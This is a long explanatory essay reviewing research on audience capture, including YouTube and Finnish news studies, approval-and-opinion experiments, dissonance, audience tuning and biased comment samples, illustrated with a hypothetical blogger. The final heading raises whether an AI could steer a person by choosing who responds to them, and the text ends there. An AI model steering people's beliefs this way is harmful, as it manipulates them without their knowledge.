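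In the group that became more extreme, production predicted viewing on three of the six markers, which were anger, power and out-group language. Viewing predicted production only for anger, three days later. In the stable group, production did not predict viewing on any marker, while viewing predicted production for negative sentiment and out-group language. Eighteen of the 24 tests showed no significant relationship.

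Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production mostly leads viewing in the extreme group, and that anger forms a loop consistent with audience capture. They add that viewers seem to influence creators' anger more than creators influence viewers'. But the test statistics for the two directions are nearly identical (3.38 and 3.20), and they measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the influence. They also don't show whether angrier viewing was followed by angrier videos or calmer ones. Viewing led production on two markers in the stable group but only one in the extreme group, which is not what we would expect if extreme audiences are the ones that capture creators.

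Viewing could also predict later videos without causing them. During the study year, Russia invaded Ukraine and inflation rose sharply, and the researchers found that anger peaked around such events. If a story breaks on Monday, people may watch furious coverage from the fastest channels that evening, and slower channels may publish theirs on Thursday. Monday's viewing would then predict Thursday's videos, although the story caused both. Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that their test cannot establish causality.

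The sample of viewers was also small. The study tracked 52 people, too few to influence any of the 34 channels, which included CNN, Fox, MSNBC and *The Ben Shapiro Show*. The 52 were a proxy for a much larger audience that the researchers did not observe, and a few people's unusual week could shift the average. The study also measured viewing, while creators respond to likes, comments and income as well. Several of the channels belong to large news organisations, which, on Munger's argument, should be among the least responsive to feedback.

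The number of tests is another reason for caution. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The study found six, but the researchers also reported whichever number of days gave the lowest p-value, which gave each test several chances to reach significance. They report no correction for either problem. The simplest correction for the number of tests would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002. With a year of daily data, the published statistics imply p-values of about 0.02 for both anger results, so neither would pass. The strongest result, that out-group language in videos predicts out-group language in viewing, would be borderline. The anger loop is a reasonable idea to test on a larger sample, but this study gives only weak support for it.

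### Finnish newspapers and their readers

News organisations, like individual creators, could drift towards their audiences. Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting*, looked for signs of this in Finland, where climate policy has become divisive although most large outlets are politically neutral. They studied 107,005 Twitter posts in which 10,646 users shared climate news between 2015 and 2023. They used retweets to sort the users into a conservative right, a moderate right and a liberal left.

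The researchers reasoned that if outlets were adapting to different audiences, the three groups should increasingly share news from different kinds of outlet. This happened to some extent. In a typical three-month period in 2015, about 34% of active conservative-right users shared at least one climate article from a tabloid. That share rose to 44% around the 2019 election and was still 41% in late 2022, while the other groups stayed between 12% and 16%. But conservative-right users also became more likely to share articles from mainstream outlets, up from 41% to 48%, which brought them closer to the other groups.

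The researchers also tested three explanations that don't require outlets to change. They found some evidence that the conservative right and the liberal left were picking different articles from the same outlet. Groups came to differ more often in the emotional tone they added to the same article, but the differences hardly grew in size. The researchers found only weak evidence that climate news was becoming part of a general political divide.

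Malkamäki and Gronow consider the tabloid pattern strong support for their first hypothesis and consistent with audience capture, but they did not observe what editors did. Conservative readers could have moved to the tabloids without the tabloids changing their coverage. The study shows audiences separating, which might give editors a reason to adapt, but it doesn't show whether any did.

### Influence from creators to audiences

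A creator and an audience can also come to agree because the creator persuades the audience. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment on this kind of persuasion. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some of these creators posted mostly about politics, and others posted about it only occasionally. One comparison group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics, and another received no recommendations.

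Simply recommending creators had a modest effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the creators' non-political content. They watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around the election, those who followed progressive creators had policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those assigned to non-political creators, roughly the distance from the middle of a group of 100 people to 54th place. This was partly because the non-political group became more conservative, perhaps because they spent more time on social media when right-wing content was doing well. But participants who followed the progressive creators also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones in their donations by about ten percentage points more than either comparison group. The researchers found no effect on whether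 people voted.

Creators who rarely discussed politics shifted participants' policy views about as much as political creators did, despite having far fewer political videos, and participants rated them as more trustworthy. Mara might have more influence over her readers' politics than a full-time pundit would. If her readers agree with her more after a year, she may have persuaded them, in which case the extra likes would not be what shaped her opinions.

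One good test of audience capture would randomly change who sees a political creator's posts for several months, track the creator's public positions, and ask privately about their beliefs. Twitter's 2021 experiment came close, but the boost lasted only about two weeks, and the researchers measured how active users were, not what they argued.

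## Does approval change what a person privately believes?

The studies of likes, retweets and political channels recorded what people published, so they cannot show whether anyone's private beliefs changed. Psychologists have tested this more directly by controlling how others react to a person's opinion and then measuring the opinion. In several experiments between the 1950s and the 1970s, people shifted towards the opinions that had won approval. In 2022, researchers who measured opinions anonymously found no sign that approval strengthens an opinion or rejection weakens it, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

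### Agreement in ordinary conversation

One early experiment tested the simpler question of whether people state more opinions when someone agrees with them. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955), 17 students on a psychology course held 24 conversations with people who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of these people were the students' friends or roommates, and the topics ranged from Marxism to Liberace.

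Each conversation had three ten-minute parts. In 17 conversations, the student only counted the other person's statements in the first part, noting which were opinions, meaning those that started with a phrase like "I think" or "I believe". In the second part, the student agreed with every opinion or repeated it in other words. In the third, the student either disagreed with every opinion or did not respond. In the other seven conversations, the student agreed in the first and last parts and stayed silent in the middle, so Verplanck could check whether opinions simply became more common as a conversation went on.

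For all 24 people, opinions made up a larger share of their statements when the student was agreeing or paraphrasing. In the first 17 conversations, the median share rose from 32% to 56% and then fell back to 33%. In the other seven, it fell from 57% to 30% and then rose to 60%. The number of statements per minute hardly changed.

These results show what people said, not what they privately believed. If Mara starts saying "I think heat pumps are noisy" instead of "Heat pumps are noisy", the count of opinions goes up even though her belief hasn't changed. The students also agreed with every opinion, so their agreement gave nobody a reason to prefer one view to another.

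The data are also open to question, which makes the experiment more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it. The students knew what result to expect, decided for themselves which statements counted, and disguised their tallies as doodles during the conversations. Only one of them used a tape recorder. Two people who talked to the same student tended to have similar recorded rates of speech, which suggests that the counts depended partly on who was counting. Verplanck considered whether the students had made up their results and rejected the idea "without hesitation". In 1961 Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond repeated the experiment and questioned how students had gathered such data. Their doubts seem reasonable, because 24 successes in 24 casual conversations is a suspiciously good record.

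### Approval for one side of an argument

To find out whether approval changes beliefs, an experimenter has to approve of only one side and then ask people what they think. Scott did this in 1957 with debaters who argued against their own views. The supposed winners moved towards the side they had argued for, while the supposed losers did not. Scott published a replication and extension two years later.

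People can talk themselves into a view just by arguing for it, even if no one reacts. But the losers had argued for a view too, so the difference between them and the winners seems to come from the verdict. It is less clear why the verdict mattered. Winners may have changed their minds because winning was pleasant, or because it suggested that their arguments were good. In the second case, they were responding to evidence, even if the evidence was false.

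The debaters also resemble a creator who panders. If Scott's result applies to Mara, she could come closer to believing a harsh post she wrote insincerely when that post succeeds.

In 1965 Insko tried a similar approach over the telephone. An interviewer said "good" when students gave answers on one side of an issue, and the students' opinions still showed the effect on a questionnaire about a week later. The delay is important because people may tell an interviewer what they think he wants to hear, but they have less reason to do so a week later on a form that seems unrelated to the call.

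Smith (1973), in *Attitude modification and duration of persistence*, examined a different kind of approval, in which a listener appears to be persuaded. Smith told 60 psychology students that they would act as experimenters and try to improve another student's opinion of labor unions. They were to do this only through the way they read out eight pairs of adjectives, which the other student used to rate unions. That student was secretly working with Smith and gave planned ratings, regardless of how the participant read. The ratings became more favourable during the session on four of the pairs and stayed the same on the other four.

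Participants then rated unions themselves, supposedly for a future study. They gave more favourable ratings on the four pairs where they seemed to have succeeded than on the other four. Because Smith compared ratings by the same people, a general liking for unions cannot explain the difference. Participants had also made no arguments for unions, so they had not persuaded themselves by arguing. However, they may have picked up the other student's answers, as people often do when they are unsure, and Smith had chosen unions because they were a neutral subject.

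Participants came back after either two or four weeks. The difference between the two sets of ratings shrank over time and had disappeared by the fourth week. Each participant had gone through the adjectives three, five or seven times, but the number of rounds affected neither the size of the change nor how long it lasted.

### Is "good" a reward or a piece of information?

These experimenters mostly thought of approval as a reward, like food for an animal that presses a lever. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, a later paper on psychotherapy, calls the aims of many such studies "somewhat naïve". Researchers had decided in advance that a word or a murmur was a reward, without considering who gave it, who received it or the setting. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose ideas the studies drew on, counted something as a reward only if it made a person repeat what they did.

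Insko and Cialdini offered a different explanation in 1969. An interviewer who says "good" after every answer in favour of something is revealing an opinion. If the person likes the interviewer and notices that their opinions differ, the person moves towards the interviewer's. A simple way to write this is

change = k × (P − B)

B is the person's own opinion, P is what they take the interviewer's opinion to be, and k is larger the more they like the interviewer. Suppose someone's opinion is 5 on an 11-point scale, they guess that the interviewer's is 9, and k is 0.2. They would move by 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 points, to 5.8. (The numbers are invented.)

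In *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes*, Ostrom and Goldstein (1970) tested the first step, that people infer an interviewer's opinion from the word "good". They used data from 90 female students, each of whom met a friendly young man posing as another participant. To make her like him, the researchers showed her a fake questionnaire in which he described himself much as she had and shared most of her opinions. He then interviewed her about pay television from behind a partition, so she could not see his face.

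The interviewer read each student 12 statements, half in favour of pay television and half against, and she said how far she agreed with each. For some students he said "good" whenever an answer favoured pay television, and for others whenever an answer opposed it. Because the statements were mixed, a student could not earn approval just by agreeing with everything.

A third of the students had seen a form on which he gave pay television the highest possible rating, a third had seen one with the lowest, and a third had seen no rating. In all three groups, students thought he favoured pay television more when he had said "good" to favourable answers than when he had said it to unfavourable ones. A few words of approval changed their estimate of his opinion even when they had just read his rating.

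For a creator, P is the perceived audience opinion. The mostly hostile comments Mara gets would probably lead her to overestimate how many readers dislike heat pumps. If she respects those readers, that mistake could affect what she believes about heat pumps. If she thinks they are fools, k is close to zero, and she may keep writing for their likes without agreeing with them.

If approval is a reward, it should strengthen an opinion the person already holds. If it instead works by revealing what others think, it should have little effect on that opinion, because the others' view is already close to the person's own. This is the usual situation for most creators, since their fans mostly applaud opinions the creators already hold.

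### A test with invented strangers

*Social feedback theory*, a recent version of the reward explanation, predicts that approval strengthens opinions through the same kind of learning as the rule for Mara's likes, applied to the opinion itself. In this account, people gradually come to hold the opinion that gets approval, even in private.

Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues tested this in Leipzig for *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (2022). They predicted that approval would push people further towards the side they were already on, rejection would push them the other way, and one of each would cancel out.

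In an anonymous online survey, participants first used a slider to rate their agreement with 23 statements about humans and animals, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The researchers needed a statement on which opinions varied widely, so they chose "The killing and eating of animals is part of human nature."

They then randomly chose some participants to come to a laboratory, while the control group stayed away. The participants sat at separate computers and were told that they would exchange opinions in anonymous groups of three. Each used the slider to give an opinion of the statement about eating animals, then had five minutes to explain it while the other two members supposedly wrote their reactions. The sound of typing in the room made this believable.

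The other members did not exist. The computer picked two reactions at random from a list of ten approving and ten rejecting ones. Participants then went through two more staged rounds, in which the other members supposedly took their turns giving opinions and receiving judgments.

Finally, everyone took a second anonymous survey online, up to two weeks after the laboratory session. The survey comes close to measuring private belief because participants received €20 whatever they answered and the supposed group members would never see their answers. Of the 270 people who finished, the researchers analysed the 229 with complete data.

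| Group | People | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no laboratory session) | 57 | 45.8 | 46.1 | +0.3 |
| Two approving reactions | 37 | 49.2 | 46.4 | −2.9 |
| Two rejecting reactions | 54 | 53.9 | 50.3 | −3.6 |
| One of each | 81 | 37.0 | 30.8 | −6.3 |
| All who received reactions | 172 | 45.0 | 40.3 | −4.7 |

Some changes differ slightly from the averages because of rounding. The falls of 4.7 points among everyone who received reactions and 6.3 points in the mixed group were statistically significant, but the changes after approval alone and rejection alone were not. Opinions also spread out among those who received reactions, with fewer people near the middle of the scale and more at the ends. Sarközi and colleagues conclude that social feedback has longer-term effects on private opinions, although not the effects they had predicted.

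### Did the reactions cause the change?

The 4.7-point fall is significant compared with no change at all. To show that the laboratory session caused it, the researchers would have to compare it with the change in the control group. The gap between the two is 5.0 points, and the published figures are enough to work out how uncertain it is:

standard error = √(24.7²/172 + 22.9²/57) ≈ 3.6

The standard deviations of people's changes in the two groups were 24.7 and 22.9. The gap between the groups is only 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in the same direction to 2 points in the opposite direction.

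Even a clear gap would not show that the reactions caused it. Only the treated participants went to the laboratory, where they also spent several minutes defending an opinion about killing animals and took part in two more rounds. Any of this could have changed their minds. Agreement with the statement fell in all three treated groups, as we would expect if the session changed their minds regardless of the reactions.

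The overall average is also a poor test of the theory. Approval should raise agreement among people who already agree with the statement and lower it among those who disagree, so the two effects would largely cancel out. Sarközi and colleagues therefore also analysed the 120 people who had first answered below 50 separately from the 109 who had answered 50 or above.

In the control group, people on both sides moved towards the middle. Those who had disagreed went up by 7.5 points, and those who had agreed went down by 7.3. This is regression to the mean, which happens whenever a measurement is noisy. Someone who puts the slider at 15 one day may be in an unusual mood, and will probably answer a little higher the next time. A move towards the middle after rejection is therefore not evidence that the rejection worked.

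The fairest comparison is between people who got two approving reactions from the invented strangers and people who got two rejecting ones, because both groups went through the same session. Whether they had first agreed or disagreed with the statement, people who got approval moved about 1.8 points further from their original opinion than people who got rejection, the opposite of the expected effect. Among those who had first disagreed, agreement rose by 5.7 points after approval and 3.9 after rejection. Among those who had first agreed, it fell by 10.0 points after approval and 8.2 after rejection.

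That is the opposite of the prediction, but the difference is so small that it is probably noise. Combining the published standard errors for the two sides gives a standard error of roughly 5.4 points for the difference. The experiment therefore does not rule out that approval strengthened opinions by up to about 9 points compared with rejection.

### Why did mixed reactions have the largest effect?

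The researchers expected one approving and one rejecting reaction to cancel out, but the participants who got one of each changed most. Theirs was the only group with a statistically significant change, partly because it was the largest. The computer drew each reaction at random from equal numbers of approving and rejecting ones, so about half of the participants were bound to get one of each. The same 6.3-point fall would not have been significant in a group of 37, the number who got two approving reactions.

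The mixed group also started with a much lower average (37.0) than the group that got two rejecting reactions (53.9). Randomisation makes such differences unlikely but doesn't prevent them. If the mixed group started low because of noise in the first survey, its average should have risen the second time, which makes its fall more surprising. But the low average may also have reflected real differences between the people. About 26% of the mixed group were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 15% of the other group, and people who already have doubts about eating animals may be more easily moved by a session that makes them think about it.

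A simple comparison with the control group gives a gap of 6.6 points (standard error 4.0), which chance could explain. The researchers also fitted a model that assumes all the groups started at the same point and adjusts for diet, age, personality and other characteristics. Its estimates imply a gap of 9.4 points (standard error about 3.8). Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, although this was one of several comparisons and nobody had predicted the result.

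If the effect is real, reward can't easily explain it. Compared with the control group, agreement in the mixed group fell by about 9 points both among people who had first disagreed with the statement and among those who had first agreed. Reward is an unlikely cause of a shift in the same direction on both sides, especially when two approving reactions had so little effect. It seems more likely that participants thought harder about killing animals, perhaps because they believed their group was divided. A replication with a different statement could show whether mixed reactions have this effect in general or only on views about eating animals.

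### How large and how lasting could the effect be?

The older experiments suggest that approval moves people towards the approved side, but the Leipzig experiment doesn't. These results may not conflict, because the experiments used very different kinds of approval. In Ostrom and Goldstein's experiment, a likeable interviewer said "good" repeatedly during a conversation. The Leipzig participants received two sentences, once, from strangers they knew nothing about. On Insko and Cialdini's explanation, k would be small for such strangers, and approval for an opinion that people already held would tell them little. Both experiments fit the idea that approval changes beliefs mainly by showing people what someone they like thinks.

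Sarközi and colleagues expect that distinct and lasting changes, at least in opinions that matter to people's identity, would require more frequent feedback from more people. Popular creators get that kind of feedback. The researchers did not measure how much participants cared about eating animals, and they note that the slider may have added noise because it is hard to set to exactly the same place twice. In every group, including the control group, answers changed by an average of 15 to 18 points in either direction.

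With so much noise, a small effect would be almost impossible to detect. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, following progressive creators for about five months moved people's policy views by around 0.1 standard deviations, equivalent to about 3 points on the Leipzig slider. An 80% chance of detecting a change of that size would require roughly 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the Leipzig approval group had 37. The Leipzig experiment is good evidence against a dramatic effect from a single round of approval, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

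How long such effects last is just as uncertain. Insko found one after about a week, and Smith's was gone after four. The Leipzig researchers took their second measurement anywhere from the same day to two weeks later, and they didn't follow people for longer. But creators receive feedback repeatedly, so a temporary effect could still matter if each new post renews it. Suppose approval moves a belief by d points a day, and the accumulated change, x, loses a fraction c of its size each day:

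x ← (1 − c)x + d

The change stops growing when the daily loss, cx, equals the daily gain, d, which happens at x = d/c. If c is 0.1, about 5% of a one-off change is left after four weeks, which is close to what Smith found. The change from a daily push of 0.2 points would then level off at 2 points, however many years the push continued. If c were 0.01, it would level off at 20 points.

How quickly the effect fades therefore matters as much as its daily size. Smith's result suggests that it fades quickly, and extra rounds of approval within a session added nothing. But the participants had little reason to think about labor unions again after they went home. Mara reads and writes about heat pumps every week. That could make a change in her opinion last longer, or it could give her enough evidence of her own to ignore the approval.

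## How could speaking to an audience change the speaker's mind?

People can learn which posts earn likes without believing what they post, so a change in belief needs a further explanation. Creators might talk themselves into a view by arguing for it, or come to believe a description they tailored to a listener they trust. They might also take their commenters' opinions as evidence, or come to think like the group they speak for. The same person could change in all of these ways, but the explanations lead to different predictions, especially about creators who earn a living from their posts.

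### A model in which approval becomes conviction

Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, show how much would follow if approval changed beliefs directly. Everyone in their simulation holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1. At each step, one person states an opinion to a random neighbour in a network, and the neighbour agrees or disagrees. The speaker keeps a score, Q, for each opinion and updates the score of the one they stated:

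Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

Here r is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and α is 0.05. This is a rearranged form of the learning rule for Mara's likes. People usually state the opinion with the higher score, and Banisch and Olbrich interpret the difference between the two scores as conviction.

In a simulation of 100 people, convictions weakened at first because everyone met about as many opponents as allies. By step 2,500 the two opinions had separated into different neighbourhoods, and convictions then grew on both sides. Nobody in the model offers an argument or avoids people who disagree.

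If a share p of the people who respond agree with an opinion, its score settles near 2p − 1. In the earlier example, 30% of Mara's possible readers disliked heat pumps, but 30 of her 38 comments came from people who did. Her score for the anti-heat-pump opinion would settle near −0.4 if a representative group responded, but near +0.58 with the comments she gets. The score for the opposite opinion would have the opposite sign in each case, so the selection of commenters alone would reverse her "conviction".

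Q measures how well other people receive an opinion. Interpreting it as conviction rests on one of Banisch and Olbrich's basic assumptions, that these experiences drive both conviction and expression. The simulation would run the same way if Q meant only "what people applaud" and private beliefs never changed. It shows that approval could divide a population in what it says. Experiments are needed to test whether people also come to believe what they say, and the one in Leipzig did not find the predicted effect.

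### Arguing for a view

People tend to feel uncomfortable when they say one thing and believe another. Leon Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance, and reasoned that people can relieve it by changing the belief to match what they said. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat the amount of dissonance as depending on

D / (D + C)

D stands for everything that clashes with the statement, such as the person's real opinion, and C for everything that fits it, such as a reward for making it. As an invented example, suppose D is 4 and C starts at 0. A small payment that adds 1 to C makes the ratio D/(D + C) 0.8, while a large one that adds 12 makes it 0.25. A larger reward gives the person a better reason for lying and leaves them less to justify, so it should change their belief less, as long as the smaller reward is enough to get them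 to speak.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour moving spools on and off a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked each man how enjoyable the tasks were, supposedly for a review by the psychology department. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average rating was −0.45 among men who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

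Raters who read transcripts of the secretly recorded conversations found the $20 men slightly more persuasive, if anything, so the $1 men had not simply argued harder. But each group had only 20 men left after the researchers excluded seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of the excluded men had refused the job or told the next student the truth. People who refuse to argue against their own opinion may also be the least likely to change it, so excluding them can exaggerate the effect.

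Reward learning predicts the opposite, that a larger reward should change people's attitudes more, and later experiments gave conflicting results. Calder (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, tried to reconcile them in an experiment with 108 women, who also told someone that a dull task was interesting. Calder varied the payment, whether the women had a choice and whether the lie had unpleasant consequences. When the lie had unpleasant consequences, women who had chosen to tell it changed their attitudes more for a smaller reward, as dissonance theory predicts, while women who had no choice changed theirs more for a larger one, as reward learning predicts. Neither pattern appeared when the lie had no unpleasant consequences.

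This makes sense if being required to lie is already a sufficient excuse. There is then little dissonance for money to reduce, and a pleasant reward can make the task itself seem better. But the design needed at least eight groups, with an average of 13 or 14 women in each, so it provides only weak evidence of how three conditions combine.

A much larger study casts doubt on the role of choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) had 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Participants wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, or suggested unrelated topics for a future committee. Researchers told some of those arguing for the policy that they were free to refuse, and simply instructed the others to write. Free choice plays the same part as a small payment,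 because someone who agrees freely has less of an excuse for what they wrote.

People who were free to refuse to write the arguments moved 1.00 point towards the policy, and people who were given no choice moved 0.97. Those who wrote about something else moved 0.47. Writing the arguments made a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, while freedom to refuse made almost none. The 1983 experiment that the team adapted had found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people per group.

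Vaidis and colleagues did not vary payment, so the $1 result could still be right. But their findings suit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people who list arguments for a policy find some of them convincing. Participants who argued for the policy did report feeling more conflicted than the others. However, the most conflicted among them ended up liking the policy less, which is hard to square with the idea that discomfort drives people to change their minds. (The policy's firmest opponents may simply have felt worst about defending it.)

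Debating tournaments provide a more natural test because organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, and before anyone had spoken, debaters estimated the probability that certain statements were true. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw the Schengen Area as mostly a disadvantage for their country. Accurate estimates improved the debaters' chance of winning a cash prize.

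The two sides' factual beliefs already differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited its case. Their estimates of how likely their side was to win in the other rooms differed by 6 points. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points and the gap in estimated chances of winning was 8. At the online tournaments, most of the effect on factual beliefs was still there the next day. Making the prize for accuracy ten times larger had no clear effect.

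The debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side and apparently did not take that into account. Their views shifted before they had an audience, whereas in Scott's experiment only the supposed winners' views shifted. If Mara is like the debaters, readers' reactions matter mainly by influencing which side she argues next.

The main objection is that these changes are shallow. Effects at the tournaments averaged about a fifth of the size of those in laboratory studies. Debaters also divided money between charities, as a rough measure of their values, and the two sides' choices barely differed before the debate and differed only slightly after it. A debater also has no history with the topic, while Mara has written about heat pumps for years.

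### Describing things as a listener sees them

People also adjust what they say to suit their listener, and may later remember their own version. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the original demonstration by Higgins and Rholes in 1978. Participants read about a man whose behaviour could seem either adventurous or reckless, then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They wrote kinder descriptions for a listener who liked him, and their memories of the text were biased in the same direction, even two weeks later. This memory bias disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did.

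Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether the listener's response mattered. They asked 65 students in Cologne to describe a man, Michael, so that a listener who knew him, Armin, could pick him out from 30 others. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told the students that Armin had either recognised Michael or failed to. The students then wrote down as much of the original text as they could remember, and coders rated how favourable each version was, from −5 to +5.

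When Armin had succeeded, recall averaged +0.84 among students who thought he liked Michael and −0.63 among those who thought he didn't. When he had failed, the averages were +0.16 and 0.00, a difference that chance could easily explain. The students had finished writing before they heard the result, so writing alone cannot explain the contrast. The researchers think a successful exchange creates a "shared reality", in which people trust a view because someone else holds it too.

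Success is also a kind of reward, so the researchers varied the listener's group instead in another experiment. Participants' memories shifted after they wrote for a member of their own group but not after they wrote for an outsider, and trust in the listener's judgment explained the difference. Outsiders can earn this trust. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that Germans' memories did shift when they wrote for three Turkish listeners who all agreed. The form of the feedback may also matter. In *Adjusting shared reality*, the same three researchers found that memories did not shift when the experimenter passed on the news of success with an outsider. A count of likes from strangers may therefore change Mara's thinking less than a reply from a heating engineer she respects.

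Researchers disagree about whether people must speak to an audience for it to change their minds. Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues, in *Effects of communication on social knowledge*, conclude from earlier work that people must produce a message, not just know the listener's attitude. Pinelli (2022) quotes a later view that a sufficiently trusted listener can change people's minds even if they produce no message.

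A more serious limitation is that these experiments measure memories of a stranger about whom participants had no opinion, which are quite different from political beliefs. The effect seems most likely when Mara writes about something new and ambiguous, such as a reader's mixed report on a heat pump in a Victorian terrace. She might describe the heat pump as a failure because her readers expect failures, and later remember it as one. Enough of these memories could eventually shift her general opinion, but nobody has shown that this happens.

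### Mistaking commenters for the public

A creator may also reason sensibly from misleading evidence, partly because people misread one another online. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just posted, and asked other people to judge the same posts. The observers saw more outrage than the users reported feeling, especially observers who spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage, hostility and extremity of whole groups.

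These are beliefs about other people. For Mara's own opinion to change, she has to treat her readers' views as evidence, which is reasonable if they own heat pumps.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that heat pumps disappoint most people with old houses. If they do, 60% of these owners are unhappy, and if they don't, 30% are. Ten owners comment on her post, and seven are unhappy. If the ten were a random sample, this result would be far more likely in the first case than in the second:

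(0.6⁷ × 0.4³) / (0.3⁷ × 0.7³) ≈ 24

Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 4 by 24 gives 6 to 1, so she should now be about 86% sure that heat pumps disappoint. But suppose unhappy owners are four times as likely as happy ones to see the post and comment. She should then expect about six in seven comments to be unhappy if heat pumps disappoint, and nearly two in three even if they don't. The actual share, seven in ten, is closer to the second figure. The same calculation now gives a ratio of about 0.5, so her estimate should fall from 20% to 11%.

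The same ten honest comments can justify opposite conclusions, depending on how they reached her. (These figures are invented too.) Mara would need to know how strongly the platform had favoured unhappy owners, which it doesn't disclose. This explanation is weaker if experienced creators already discount their comments, which they may do because many of them know that angry people write more. Brady and colleagues measured what people believe about others, so their results cannot show how much creators discount comments.

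### Speaking as a member of a group

Expressing an opinion can also be a way of belonging. In *Strategic attitude expressions as identity performance and identity creation in interaction*, O'Reilly, Mannion and colleagues (2024) matched 1,368 people in Europe into pairs, let them chat for three minutes and asked each person 11 yes-or-no questions about the war in Ukraine. Some pairs saw each other's answers after every question. Others saw only answers to trivial questions, such as whether a character in an ID code was a letter or a number.

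Partners who agreed on the opening question and knew it gave the same answer to an average of 7.16 of the 11 questions, compared with 6.76 for partners who agreed on it without knowing. The second figure is a baseline, since people who agree about refugees will often agree about weapons too, even when they aren't trying to fit in. Partners saw each other's answers only after giving their own, so they could not copy them. They seem to have guessed what someone like their partner would say.

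O'Reilly and colleagues' data don't really support another of their conclusions, that people moved away from partners who disagreed with them at the start. These pairs matched on 6.08 questions when they could see each other's answers and 6.21 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The significant difference the researchers report comes from comparing these pairs with pairs who agreed on the first question and so started one match ahead.

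Even the extra agreement of 0.4 questions may not reflect what participants believed, because they knew their partners would see their answers. The researchers say their account does not depend on whether people expressed their true attitudes.

Gonzales and Hancock provided better evidence in 2008 that a public role can affect how people privately see themselves. They asked students to present themselves as either outgoing or reserved, and those who did so on a public blog later described themselves as more like the role than those who did so in a private document. Walther and colleagues reported in 2011 that feedback made such shifts larger. But people can change their view of their own personality more easily than their opinion on a topic like heat pumps, since most can remember being both outgoing and shy.

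### Telling the explanations apart

If researchers could measure Mara's private belief about heat pumps before and after each of three events, the explanations would lead them to expect different results.

| Explanation | She drafts a harsh post but never publishes it | She publishes it, and a reader she trusts rejects it | She reads harsh comments but writes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a view | She becomes more critical | She still becomes more critical | Little change |
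| Suiting a trusted listener | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Taking comments as evidence | No change | She becomes less critical | She becomes more critical |
| Speaking for a group | Little change | She becomes less critical if the reader belongs to her group | She becomes more critical if the commenters belong to her group |

The evidence and group membership explanations are the hardest to separate. If Mara is treating comments as evidence, learning that the commenters were unrepresentative should undo most of the change in her opinion. If she is adapting to a group, that information should matter less, and her opinions may also change on subjects she has never written about, such as electric cars, because her readers tend to share a view on those too.

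### What difference does money make?

Dissonance theory supports, up to a point, the idea that a professional who writes for money is less likely to change her mind than an amateur who writes for approval. If Mara earns a great deal from a harsh post, she can tell herself that she wrote it for the money. But online income often arrives in small amounts spread over many posts, so the pay for each one may be closer to $1 than to $20. Calder's results also suggest that higher pay should make a freelancer who chooses her subjects less likely to come to believe what she writes, but make an employed presenter who has to read a script more likely to believe it, at least when the script does some harm.

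Money also affects how much a creator argues. Festinger and Carlsmith paid each participant for one short conversation, whereas a successful post may lead Mara to write twenty more. If pay halved each post's effect on her beliefs but led her to write three times as many, the total effect could still be larger. This matters most if people persuade themselves by thinking of arguments, since a well-paid writer still has to think of them.

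A creator's reason for pleasing an audience may matter more than the amount she earns. Kopietz, Echterhoff and colleagues (2007), in *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory*, say that speakers' memories shift to the extent that they feel they share a reality with their listeners. By that reasoning, a cynic who flatters readers for subscriptions should keep an accurate memory, while the memory of a creator who likes and trusts the same readers would be more likely to shift, even if she earned the same amount.

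Being paid does not correct a biased sample of comments, and it may make the bias worse, because a professional has good reason to listen most closely to paying subscribers, who are even more selected than commenters. A creator who leaves the group also risks losing subscription income. Mara could keep up a role that she privately regards as a job, or she could find it easier to agree with her subscribers.

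## Could an AI steer a person by choosing who responds to them?

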